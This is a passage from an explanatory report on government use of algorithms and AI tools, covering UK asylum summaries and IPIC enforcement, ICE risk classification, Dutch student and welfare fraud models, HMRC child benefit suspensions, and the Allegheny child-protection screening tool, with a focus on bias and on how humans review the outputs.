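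The comparison is unreliable because the test has changed. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to withdraw a summary. Now a summary fails if specialists find it useless for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or lower for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a poor score there is not enough to fail it, so the summary that omitted the bribe could pass. The higher failure rate may come from stricter marking of some faults, but the new test is more lenient about omissions, the fault a caseworker is least likely to notice.

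The inbox received seven reports in four months. If 15 per cent of some 27,000 summaries were bad, that is about 4,000. Caseworkers may have noticed many of these and read the transcript without emailing a report, or they may not have noticed them.

The search tool now gets even less attention. Norris told parliament in April that specialists were still testing it. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing was over, according to EIN.

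The same article reports that the Home Office has made about 42 per cent fewer first asylum decisions per month on average since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29 per cent. Any time the tools save has therefore not yet led to faster decisions overall. The Home Office has also struggled to replace staff who left, so the tools may not be the cause of the delays.

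John Tuckett, the chief inspector of borders and immigration, found signs that some caseworkers had improperly used other chatbots, Copilot and ChatGPT, in decision letters and interviews, according to ZurZeit. Checks on the two official tools would not detect this.

### What applicants are told

Applicants can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary. Turley confirmed in August that the Home Office does not specifically tell them it has used AI on their claim.

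In March 2026 Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned from three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* sets out their main arguments:

- An applicant can't correct a summary that she doesn't know exists. Fairness therefore requires the Home Office to tell her about the tool and show her the output, and failing to do so is probably unlawful.
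- A caseworker must consider all the relevant evidence. One who relies on the summary may miss some of it, or decide on the basis of a factual mistake.
- A public body must make reasonable inquiries before it acts. The Home Office may have failed to do this if it did not properly investigate how accurate the tools were and whether they were biased.

The opinion is an argument by lawyers for a campaign group, and no court is known to have ruled on it. A Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers decide every claim and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

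This is a good answer if caseworkers read the whole transcript, as Norris said they must, because a bad summary then does little harm. But Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that nobody requires caseworkers to check the summary against the transcript. Caseworkers who read the summary first may also read the transcript less carefully, and experiments on automation bias suggest that this is a real risk. None of the caseworkers interviewed in the pilot thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but people are not very good at noticing such influence.

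The Home Office could test whether caseworkers notice errors in the summaries by planting some in a trial with practice cases and counting how many caseworkers spot them. It has promised to publish new evaluations. Neither tool was on the government's public register of algorithms in October 2026, and the Home Office told campaigners that it was filling in the records retrospectively.

### How IPIC picks cases for enforcement

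Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) is a program for immigration enforcement staff. It uses what the Home Office calls business rules, which select records that meet certain conditions and recommend a next step to consider. A hypothetical rule might select everyone whose last appeal failed more than 60 days ago and who has no application pending, and recommend considering their removal. IPIC ranks the results by priority, and a member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation.

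Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, spent a year requesting documents before the Home Office released redacted user guides. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* describes these guides. Staff must give a reason for rejecting a tool's recommendation but not for accepting one, and they have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance.

Asking staff to explain why they rejected a recommendation can be useful, because the people who write the rules need to know when a rule picks the wrong cases. Dutch probation officers also had to give reasons for departing from OxRec. But requiring explanations only for rejections makes accepting quicker, which gives staff with a backlog a reason to accept. The shorter time limit on acceptances is harder to justify, because a wrongly accepted recommendation can do the migrant more harm than a wrongly rejected one. The Home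 Office could remove most of the imbalance by requiring a short reason for acceptances as well as rejections.

The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection and freedom of information regulator, that a person reviews every recommendation that leads to a decision affecting a migrant, and that managers set no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It said staff are encouraged to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that an accepted recommendation doesn't take effect until someone enters the action in the main casework system.

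The two accounts are compatible, because a person can look at every case and still have a reason to click "accept". The released documents don't show how often staff reject recommendations or how often they should have, so it's unclear whether review is constrained in practice.

The Home Office and Privacy International disagree about what IPIC is for. The Home Office says that it only helps staff decide which case to take next, and makes no recommendations on whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International found references in the training materials to bail conditions, deportations and the scheme for EU citizens living in Britain. Both could be right if IPIC recommends that staff review a person's bail conditions without recommending what those conditions should be. The choice of whom to review would still matter, because a person whose file nobody opens is much less likely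 to be removed.

Careful review also depends on accurate records. Privacy International notes that the Home Office has had thousands of cases listed under the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. If a rule selects someone because of another person's expired visa, an official who checks the recommendation against the same database will find that the record supports it.

### The regulator's response so far

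The ICO has dealt with IPIC twice, on different questions. It first had to decide whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents. In its *Decision notice* (2024), the ICO agreed that migrants could use the withheld details to avoid enforcement. It also accepted the Home Office's description of the tool and saw no sign of a wider use in the training guide.

The ICO had read the unredacted user guides, so its view is better informed than an outsider's. But it was applying freedom of information law, and did not examine whether IPIC complies with data protection law or watch anyone use the tool. Even this limited process took more than a year, from the request in October 2023 to the decision in November 2024.

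On 18 August 2025 Privacy International filed a data protection complaint with the ICO about the Home Office's IPIC tool. In the complaint, summarised in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, the group asks the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using IPIC or at least bring it into line with the law. It argues that the human review is too weak, that migrants don't know about the tool, and that filtering cases by nationality may be discriminatory.

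The complaint also covers a tool used on people who must wear a GPS ankle tag while on immigration bail. Every three months, an official reviews whether the tag is still appropriate. The software recommends keeping it or switching to a device the person carries, and according to the complaint, the official can only accept or reject the recommendation. The software also calculates a "harm score" that sets the minimum time a person must wear the tag. If the complaint is right about this, no one decides that minimum case by case, so the score is an automated decision. Home Office staff used the tool for more than 1,700 reviews in 80 days in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*.

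Computer Weekly reported in August 2025 that the ICO was investigating. It does not appear to have published a decision since.

### The visa sorting tool

The Home Office gave up an earlier tool much faster. From 2015 it had used software to rate visa applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality. Officials gave red applications more scrutiny and refused them more often. Past refusals helped determine which nationalities counted as risky, so refusing more people from one country could make later applicants from there look riskier.

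The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, challenged the tool's lawfulness in court through judicial review, arguing that it discriminated by nationality. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a judge ruled. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*, which reports on the newer tools, mentions the case.

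The threat of a ruling protected everyone who applied afterwards, which no individual complaint could have done. But because the case ended early, no court decided whether the tool was unlawful, and the Home Office did not have to reopen earlier refusals.

### The US tool that stopped recommending release

Records released in the United States also show what happened to people. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports immigrants, has used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide since 2013. After an arrest, an officer enters details such as the person's criminal record, family ties and time in the country. The software uses these to estimate whether the person is dangerous or likely to abscond, and recommends what to do with them while their case is pending. Officers and their supervisors decide, and can depart from the recommendation.

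In mid-2017 ICE changed the software so that it could no longer recommend release. An officer who wanted to release someone then had to do so without the software recommending it, however low the person's risk.

The New York Civil Liberties Union obtained ICE's data for the New York area through a freedom of information lawsuit. From 2013 to June 2017, ICE released about 47 per cent of the people its own assessment had rated as low risk. From then until September 2019, it released about 3 per cent.

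The change in the software probably doesn't explain the whole drop. In January 2017, President Trump had ordered ICE to detain more people, so officers may have released fewer people because their managers expected it. The data can't separate the two effects, but they show that officers' freedom to override the software did little to help low-risk detainees once the agency no longer wanted to release them.

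In February 2020 the Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, sued on behalf of José Velesaca and others whom ICE had detained in New York. They argued in *Velesaca* that ICE had adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody, although the law required it to consider each person individually. In March 2020 a federal judge found that they would probably win and ordered ICE's New York office to end the practice and make individual decisions. The order came almost three years after the change and did not cover ICE's other offices. The parties later settled.

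### Appeals and administrative review in Britain

A refused asylum seeker in Britain can appeal to an independent tribunal. The judge hears the applicant and looks at the evidence afresh, so an appeal can correct a refusal based on a bad summary even if nobody at the hearing knows the summary was bad. For the same reason, the Home Office is unlikely to learn from the ruling what was wrong with the tool.

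Appeals took almost 50 weeks on average in spring 2025, according to EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*. The queue has grown since. ECRE's *UK*, a news summary by a European refugee network, put it at more than 80,000 people at the end of 2025, and Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* gives 104,400 appeals. Judges may use a restricted version of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to summarise files and prepare hearings, but not to weigh the evidence.

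Most people refused a visa or permission to stay have no right of appeal. A 2014 law reduced the types of immigration decision that people could appeal from 17 to four, keeping appeals for asylum and human rights claims. Many of the other decisions now get an administrative review, in which Home Office staff check the original decision for mistakes, usually for a fee of £80.

The borders inspectorate examined these reviews in 2025 and published its findings in June 2026 (Tuckett, *An inspection of Administrative Reviews*). Applicants in Britain have 14 days to ask for a review, and the government had promised to answer within 28 days. In June 2025, reviews took an average of 185 days for people already in Britain and 207 days for people abroad. The Home Office had stopped mentioning the 28-day standard in 2021, and it warned on its website of waits of 12 months or more. While they waited,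 students missed the start of their courses and workers lost job offers.

The reviewers did better on quality than on timeliness. Inspectors read 121 of the main review unit's decisions and found that, in most of them, reviewers had identified and corrected mistakes well. However, reviewers can usually consider only the evidence that the first official had. That is enough to find an overlooked bank statement, but an earlier inspection found the process of "little or no value" when the official had simply not believed the applicant. If a reviewer decides that a refusal made abroad should be reconsidered, the case goes back to the office that refused it, and sometimes to the same official.

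In Tuckett's report, his predecessor David Bolt warns that this record is a bad sign for the government's idea of replacing the tribunal in some asylum cases with a body outside the courts. That body would be independent of the Home Office, unlike the review unit. But many asylum refusals depend on whether the official believed the applicant, and administrative review has been weakest in such cases.

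Neither channel helps someone whom IPIC has selected for enforcement. Because a recommendation to open a file is not a refusal, the person cannot appeal against it or have it reviewed until it leads to a formal decision, and perhaps not even then. They can ask the Home Office for a copy of their data, complain to the ICO or go to court, but they would first have to know that IPIC exists.

The borders inspector may look at the two asylum tools next. He has asked Open Rights Group for more information while he draws up his list of inspections for the coming year, according to Bot Mutiny. His office reported in 2025 that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools varied. An inspection of both could include reading case files and questioning caseworkers. But he can only recommend changes, and the Home Office can take a long time to act on them. In 2020 it agreed to publish a full evaluation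 of administrative review and expected to finish by the end of that summer. In August 2025 it had a finished draft and was asking for another extension.

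## Fraud checks on students and families: what reporters and rights groups reconstructed

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant than those who live at home. From 2012 to June 2023, the agency that pays the grants, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), used a formula to help choose which of these students to investigate for fraud. It stopped after reporters found that nearly all the students who had contested an accusation with a lawyer's help had a migration background, meaning that they or a parent had been born abroad.

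Journalists also examined fraud checks on welfare claimants in Rotterdam and Amsterdam and on families in the United Kingdom. How much they could prove depended on the material they obtained, which ranged from families' own accounts to a complete copy of a model.

### How DUO chose which students to visit

In 2024 a vocational student received 296.51 euros a month if she lived away from her parents and 90.85 if she lived with them, according to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, a briefing based on government documents, court files and interviews. Some students claimed the higher amount while living at home. After a newspaper reported this in 2009, the government had the law tightened. DUO no longer had to prove that a student lived with her parents. It only had to show it was plausible that she did not live at her registered address. It could also send inspectors to her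 door and fine her.

The formula gave each student between 0 and 180 points, based on age, distance from the parents' address and type of education. Younger students and those who lived near their parents scored higher. DUO then applied a weight for education, from 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational training to 0.8 for university. If age and distance were worth 100 points, the result would be:

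vocational student, level 1 or 2: 100 × 1.2 = 120

university student: 100 × 0.8 = 80

The developers set these weights using experience and what they called common sense rather than calculating them from past cases. DUO never evaluated whether the formula found fraud.

The points put each student in one of five risk categories. Employees then went through the list by hand, concentrating on the three highest categories, and decided whom to visit. They looked for students who lived with a relative or an older person, or in a home with many residents for its size. They passed over students who lived in student housing, alone or with a partner. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that DUO considered students who lived with a brother or an aunt a potential risk, although the law entitled them to the higher grant.

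Private companies made 24,000 home visits for DUO between 2012 and 2022. They reported back, and DUO's staff decided whether the student had cheated. A student who lost two years of the higher grant had to repay about 4,000 euros, and a first fine could add as much as half that amount.

### Bias in the formula and in the manual selection

In June 2023 a group of news organisations, including the higher education news service HOP and the investigative platform Investico, published a survey of 32 lawyers who had represented 376 students in disputes with DUO over ten years. The lawyers judged that 367 of the students (97.6 per cent) had a migration background. Students who hire lawyers are not a random sample of those DUO visited, so the survey couldn't measure bias in the checks, but the high percentage was a strong reason to look for it.

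The reporters also found that DUO had accused almost 10,000 students over the decade. More than 6,000 objected, and one in five succeeded. Students won about a quarter of the nearly 1,500 court cases. For years, none of this led DUO to re-examine how it picked people. Lawyers and some of DUO's own employees had also raised concerns about bias, but according to Amnesty International, the agency did not investigate those concerns properly.

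Soon after the press reports, the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, told parliament that DUO should check only a random sample of students for the time being, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*. He also commissioned the accountancy firm PwC to investigate. In March 2024 PwC confirmed that the system had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background, and the government apologised.

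PwC had no hard figures on students' backgrounds, so it worked from surnames and estimates. The research organisation Algorithm Audit then used data from the national statistics office and found students of non-European descent heavily overrepresented at every stage of the process. Even among students with a low risk score, those of non-European descent received more visits than others, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

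The last finding matters most for human review. The formula had already rated these students as unlikely to cheat, so it can hardly explain why inspectors visited some groups more than others. A more likely explanation is the manual selection, in which staff were suspicious of students who lived with relatives. Visiting a student despite a low score overrides the formula, and here the overrides made the checks less equal.

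NL Times reported that DUO accepted that the distortion was stronger than PwC had thought, but stressed that it was an unintended effect of how the process was set up. Amnesty International considers intention irrelevant and calls the result racial discrimination. It also accuses DUO of discriminating against vocational students as a social group, which the government has not acknowledged.

Some of the students accused after the biased selection probably did live with their parents, but the studies of the selection can't show how many. The government decided not to determine which students had broken the rules. In October 2024 a court had annulled one of DUO's decisions because a discriminatory profile had led to the investigation. The next month the minister announced that DUO would reverse all decisions based on the system since 2012 and that the students would receive financial restitution.

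That was 17 months after the press reports. The reversal should also help people who never appealed, such as Karima, a medical student who told Amnesty International that she had missed the six-week deadline. Another former student, Ghizlan, had said the earlier apology "won't give me my years back".

### Rotterdam: testing a copy of the model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to some 30,000 people. From 2017, the city used a model built by the consulting firm Accenture to rank them by their estimated risk of breaking the rules, and those in the top 10 per cent could face an investigation. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED used freedom of information laws to obtain the model, including its code and the data the city had trained it on. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) describes what they did with it.

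They began with an invented man of 30, born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th, with higher numbers meaning greater risk. They then changed his details a few at a time:

| Change | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Female instead of male | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

The danger zone began at 27,000, so the invented mother was in it without having done anything suspicious.

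The reporters also scored about 12,700 real people from the training data. Those who had not met the Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to fall in the high-risk group as those who had. The code also showed that when a caseworker typed a comment about a client, the software recorded only that a comment existed, so "shows desire to achieve results" affected the score in the same way as "shows no desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model used their comments.

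Outsiders with a copy of a model can find out how it would score any number of people, real or invented, but not what an investigator did with the score, such as clearing a mother after one phone call or searching her home. Rotterdam also refused to release data on whether investigators had found more violations in some groups than in others. The reporters could therefore show that the model rated people who spoke Dutch poorly as riskier, but not whether those people broke the rules more often.

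The training data could not have settled that question for every group anyway. It included only 52 people under 27, when a sample matching their share of welfare recipients would have included about 880. Yet being young raised the score more than any other characteristic.

In 2021 Rotterdam councillor Richard Moti insisted that there was no bias in the model's input or output. But Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, later told the reporters that the city's own tests had found some groups overrepresented among people rated high-risk, and that it had removed some of the variables responsible. Rotterdam suspended the model in late 2021 after a critical outside review, more than a year before the reporters published their tests. In 2023 the city was still working on a replacement.

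### Amsterdam: a model that failed its pilot

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, its model for scoring new welfare applications, for bias before putting it into general use. The model used 15 characteristics, none of which was gender or nationality. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city hoped the model would select fewer people for investigation than its staff did, and be right more often. City officials handed over the code and documents as soon as reporters asked, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

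In a first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had specialists re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

Whether a model looks biased depends on what one counts. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original version:

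| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows look worse for non-Dutch applicants, but the last looks worse for Dutch ones. The figures also imply how many people in each group needed no investigation:

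Dutch: 13.7 / 25.9 = 53 per cent

non-Dutch: 17.7 / 43.9 = 40 per cent

When two groups differ like this, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The difference itself may not be real, because caseworkers had decided which past applications deserved an investigation, and the city admitted that these decisions were partly subjective.

The city chose the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. To close the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, it retrained the model with different weights for past cases. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had deserved an investigation and more weight to those who had not. It did the opposite for Western applicants. The gap almost disappeared, but the model became less fair to full-time parents.

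From June to August 2023 the city used the retrained model on all incoming applications, this time with real investigations. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. The number of investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. In late November the city announced it was shelving the project.

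The city could easily have fixed one of these problems by raising the threshold of 0.56, which was probably too low. More than half of the past cases used for training deserved an investigation, whereas staff normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The reversal of the bias was harder to explain, and the city could not know which group another correction would disadvantage. The city said it stopped because it had tried to remove the bias and had seen it return in the opposite direction.

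The council that represents Amsterdam's welfare clients had opposed Smart Check. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues against such models in general, on the grounds that statistical corrections can't remove a bias that comes from society and that profiling punishes people for belonging to a group. It calls on governments to ban all risk profiling in social security. By that reasoning, even a successful pilot would not have justified Smart Check.

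The caseworkers were biased too, which weakens this position. Under the old procedure they wrongly investigated women more often than men, though they seem to have been slightly easier on non-Dutch applicants than on Dutch ones. Without Smart Check, applicants presumably still face those caseworkers. But the city wanted the model to do better than its staff, and the pilot gave little sign that it did.

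In Amsterdam, Lighthouse Reports could compare the model's flags with what investigators later concluded, which it could not do in Rotterdam. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the reporters' tests and returned the totals. The reporters therefore had to place some trust in the city. It could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, though the reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

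### United Kingdom: child benefit and missing return flights

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax office, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally have to live in the UK to qualify, but HMRC may hear nothing from them between a child's birth and 16th birthday. To find parents who had emigrated, HMRC used travel records held by the Home Office, the ministry that also runs the asylum tools described earlier. The most complete account of what followed is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the government's spending watchdog.

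The records came mainly from details that airlines send before departure, so they could include people who never boarded. They also covered only flights, so someone who flew to France and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. The same was true of someone who flew out of Belfast and came back through Dublin and over the land border.

HMRC knew that the data had gaps. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked the payroll tax system (PAYE) for signs that a parent was still working in Britain. This removed 12 per cent of the people the Home Office had identified. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 while it made enquiries, and found 61 per cent of them ineligible.

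At a workshop in May 2025, operational and policy staff decided to move the PAYE check to the end of the process. HMRC told the auditors that the experienced staff were not available in time and that the check was too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. A minister had given parliament a different reason, that HMRC left the check out "to streamline the process" (UK Parliament (2025)).

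HMRC also unknowingly extended the Home Office's travel search from one year to five, and as a result questioned some parents about absences from before their child was born.

Between August and October 2025, HMRC stopped payments to 23,794 families and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. Parents who had travelled to other European countries got a 14-page form with 73 questions.

HMRC says it did not automate these decisions, because a member of staff carried out each suspension. If so, there was human review, but the employee had no payroll check to compare with the travel record, and the guidance was to suspend first and ask afterwards. The closest of this report's labels is uninformed review, because staff lacked the evidence that the computer was wrong, although they did know why it had picked the parent.

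### How families and reporters got the suspensions stopped

The Detail, an investigative news site in Northern Ireland, and the Guardian began publishing families' stories in the autumn of 2025. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family missed its flight because a child had a seizure at the departure gate. Because the families knew where they had been, the reporters could show that the matching software was wrong without having a copy of it.

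Calls from parents to HMRC also rose, from 403 in the week of 22 September to 2,156 three weeks later. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it realised around mid-October that it had to act. It still opened 5,240 more enquiries in the week of 20 October, its highest weekly total, before stopping at the end of the month.

HMRC then apologised, let parents confirm by telephone that they were eligible, and ran a simpler PAYE check on the suspended cases. By mid-November it had used that check to restore 5,327 payments without parents having to prove anything. It also promised to give people a month to reply before suspending their payments in future. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* pointed out that the new check still would not help parents who were self-employed or lived on benefits.

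HMRC's correction took weeks, whereas DUO's students waited more than a decade. This is probably partly because HMRC stopped thousands of payments at almost the same time and gave each parent the supposed reason in a letter. Dutch students visited by inspectors could not have known that the formula had counted their type of education against them.

By 27 July 2026 HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the families as eligible and about 9,300 as ineligible, with about 100 cases still open, according to a letter to parliament from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026). In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 families (90 per cent) were eligible. HMRC had earlier told MPs that it had resumed payments to 17,048 families by the end of December, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. Some press reports treated all of these payments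 as wrongly suspended. HMRC later corrected its data.

Neither of the final numbers is exact. HMRC may have accepted some parents who had left, because confirming eligibility by telephone was easy. It also ends payments to people who do not reply, some of whom may have been eligible but missed the letter or gave up on the form.

The missing PAYE check, which most accounts blame, explains only part of the harm. Stopping payments before asking parents did at least as much damage. Once restored, the check cleared 5,327 families, little more than a third of those who proved eligible. It might have cleared more if some had not already phoned in, but thousands would probably have lost their payments even if the check had been there from the start. In the pilot, which included the check, HMRC also suspended payments to 1,411 eligible parents.

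### Parliament, the auditors and the restart

The House of Commons Treasury Committee called HMRC's approach "cavalier", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. In December 2025, HMRC's internal auditors found that no senior official had been responsible for the scheme and that staff had dropped the PAYE check without formally assessing the risks. The National Audit Office agreed in June 2026 that HMRC had paid too little attention to the effect on families, but it thought the travel data useful and urged HMRC not to give up on such methods. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee opened its own inquiry (*HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, 2026).

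HMRC backdated the payments it restored. By April 2026 it had also paid 51 people a total of 3,200 pounds in compensation, about 63 pounds each. It cited the small sum and the low number of complaints as signs that the effect on families was limited. But people had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, and HMRC could not tell the auditors how long, on average, families had gone without their money.

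The scheme restarted in March 2026, at first with 50 new cases a week. HMRC now checks PAYE records first, uses ferry and rail data, and leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. Parents keep their payments while they answer the first letter. In almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July, the parents were ineligible, so most of the parents HMRC contacts may still be entitled to the money.

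HMRC expects to save less than the 350 million pounds it had forecast over five years. Marks wrote that HMRC may search further back in the travel records to make up some of the difference, with safeguards against questioning parents about absences before they claimed.

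## Child-protection screeners and judges: statistics on when people overrule a score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, gives its child-protection hotline staff a risk score to help them decide which families to investigate. Staff can disagree with the score and often do. The county has shared years of scores and decisions with researchers, including some of its critics. For a time, staff also saw the wrong scores because of a software fault, which let researchers study how experienced staff responded to mistaken advice.

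Other researchers have studied American judges who saw risk scores before deciding on bail or a sentence. Their results are less encouraging.

### What the hotline screener sees

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. State law requires an investigation of every report of abuse, so the tool can affect decisions only on other reports, most of them about neglect. A screener takes the call, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to send an investigator. A supervisor approves or changes the recommendation.

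The tool estimates the probability that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years, and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. It uses records including earlier reports, jail, juvenile probation, mental health treatment and public benefits. A score of 20 means that the estimate is in the top 5 per cent of the cases used to test the model, but courts remove fewer than half of the children with that score, according to *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a statistics nonprofit.

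The screener sees only one result for the whole household, based on the child with the highest score. In the audit's example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. Even if the report concerns only the five-year-old, the family counts as high-risk.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services set out the current defaults in a research summary of April 2024:

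| Household | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score 18 to 20, and a child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", no number | Investigate |
| Highest score 1 to 12, and every child 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", no number | Do not investigate |
| All others | The number | None |

Supervisors can override either default, and the department says they do so regularly. An early study the department cites found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the high-risk defaults. The low-risk default began in November 2018.

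### The fault that showed screeners wrong scores

The software fault gave screeners false scores on real reports about children, an experiment no ethics committee would approve. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool could treat a family with a long history as having none. As a result, the faulty scores were usually too low. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the problem lasted until February 2019 and that the screeners did not know about it.

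De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct records and compared them with those the screeners had seen. They used 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those the county had to investigate anyway. At the time, a placement score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory" label, which only a supervisor could override.

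| Reports received after the tool's introduction | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Shown score 11–15, correct or too high | around 30% |
| Shown score 11–15, should have been higher | almost 60% |
| All reports with the mandatory label | 66% |
| Reports with the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |

Screeners investigated the underrated families about twice as often as the others, whereas the first two rows would be the same if they had simply followed the score on the screen. They investigated families who should have had the mandatory label at roughly the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the score shown was more than 12 points too low. In the 11–15 range, the county opened a case for more than half of the underrated families it investigated, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

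The screeners also took the tool into account. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its introduction, but their choice of families changed. Among families that the correct formula would have labelled mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Screeners seem to have been better at finding children the software had missed than at sparing families a needless investigation when a score was too high. They still investigated 57 per cent of the families given the mandatory label by mistake, and below the top range of scores they showed little sign of discounting inflated scores.

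The recalculated scores are an imperfect standard because some records changed after the screener's decision, for example when staff identified a different person as the suspected perpetrator. If investigations added information that raised the recalculated scores, they would match the screeners' decisions better than they should. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes were unlikely to affect the scores as much as the false zeros did.

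### Why the screeners could compensate

Screeners had to review the tool's score without an explanation of it. According to the county's summary of a later interview study, they did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different details to find out. Some also felt pressure to follow its recommendations.

When the tool counted a family's earlier reports as zero, screeners could still open the data system and read those reports. They had also heard the caller, and many had made these decisions for years without a score. Dutch probation officers also knew a good deal about the people they assessed with OxRec, but their training had encouraged them to doubt their own judgment.

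De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that showing screeners the values behind each score might have exposed the fault. It might also have made them less careful, because they could have seen a neat list of inputs and thought they didn't need to open the original records.

The screeners were not looking for a software fault, so their overrides corrected individual decisions but did not repair the tool, which kept producing wrong scores for two and a half years after its launch.

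De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired after 2016 would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova studied this using reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They classed screeners as senior if they had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool's introduction, and as junior if they had started later and handled at least 300. For similar cases with the same score, senior screeners were much more likely to investigate. Less experienced staff followed the score more closely.

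The study found no evidence that experience affected how well screeners compensated for wrong scores. This is reassuring, but the newcomers worked alongside people who remembered making decisions without the score. The result might be different in an office where everyone had learned the job with it.

### Whether the tool widened racial gaps

Black people make up 13.5 per cent of the county's population, but more than half of the reports involve a Black child. Three groups of researchers have studied how the tool affects this disparity, and their findings seem to conflict.

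*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the screeners' decisions with those the formula alone would have made. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points, but the screeners reduced it to 9. WNYC's *The Biases Behind Predictive Algorithms for Child Welfare Tracking* reported that screeners disagreed with the scores at least a third of the time. According to the ACLU audit, some screeners disregarded a high score if they thought it came mainly from the family's poverty. They had to guess, because they couldn't see the inputs.

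Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared screeners using the tool with screeners before they had it. They used reports from 2010 to 2020 and a method called difference-in-differences:

effect on the gap = (change for Black children) − (change for white children)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a change in the county's budget. It assumes that without the tool, both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2016, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it.

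Before the tool, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely than reports about white children to lead to an investigation, and 6 points more likely when the risk scores were the same. The tool reduced the first gap by 3.3 points and the second by 3.1. It also reduced the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48 per cent. For removals, abuse reports could also serve as a comparison, because the county had to investigate them with or without a score.

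The racial gap in investigations can narrow because more white families are investigated, even without a large drop for Black families. In an earlier draft, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) noted that the tool seemed to have raised the investigation rate for white children with high scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues had also found that the overall rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children.

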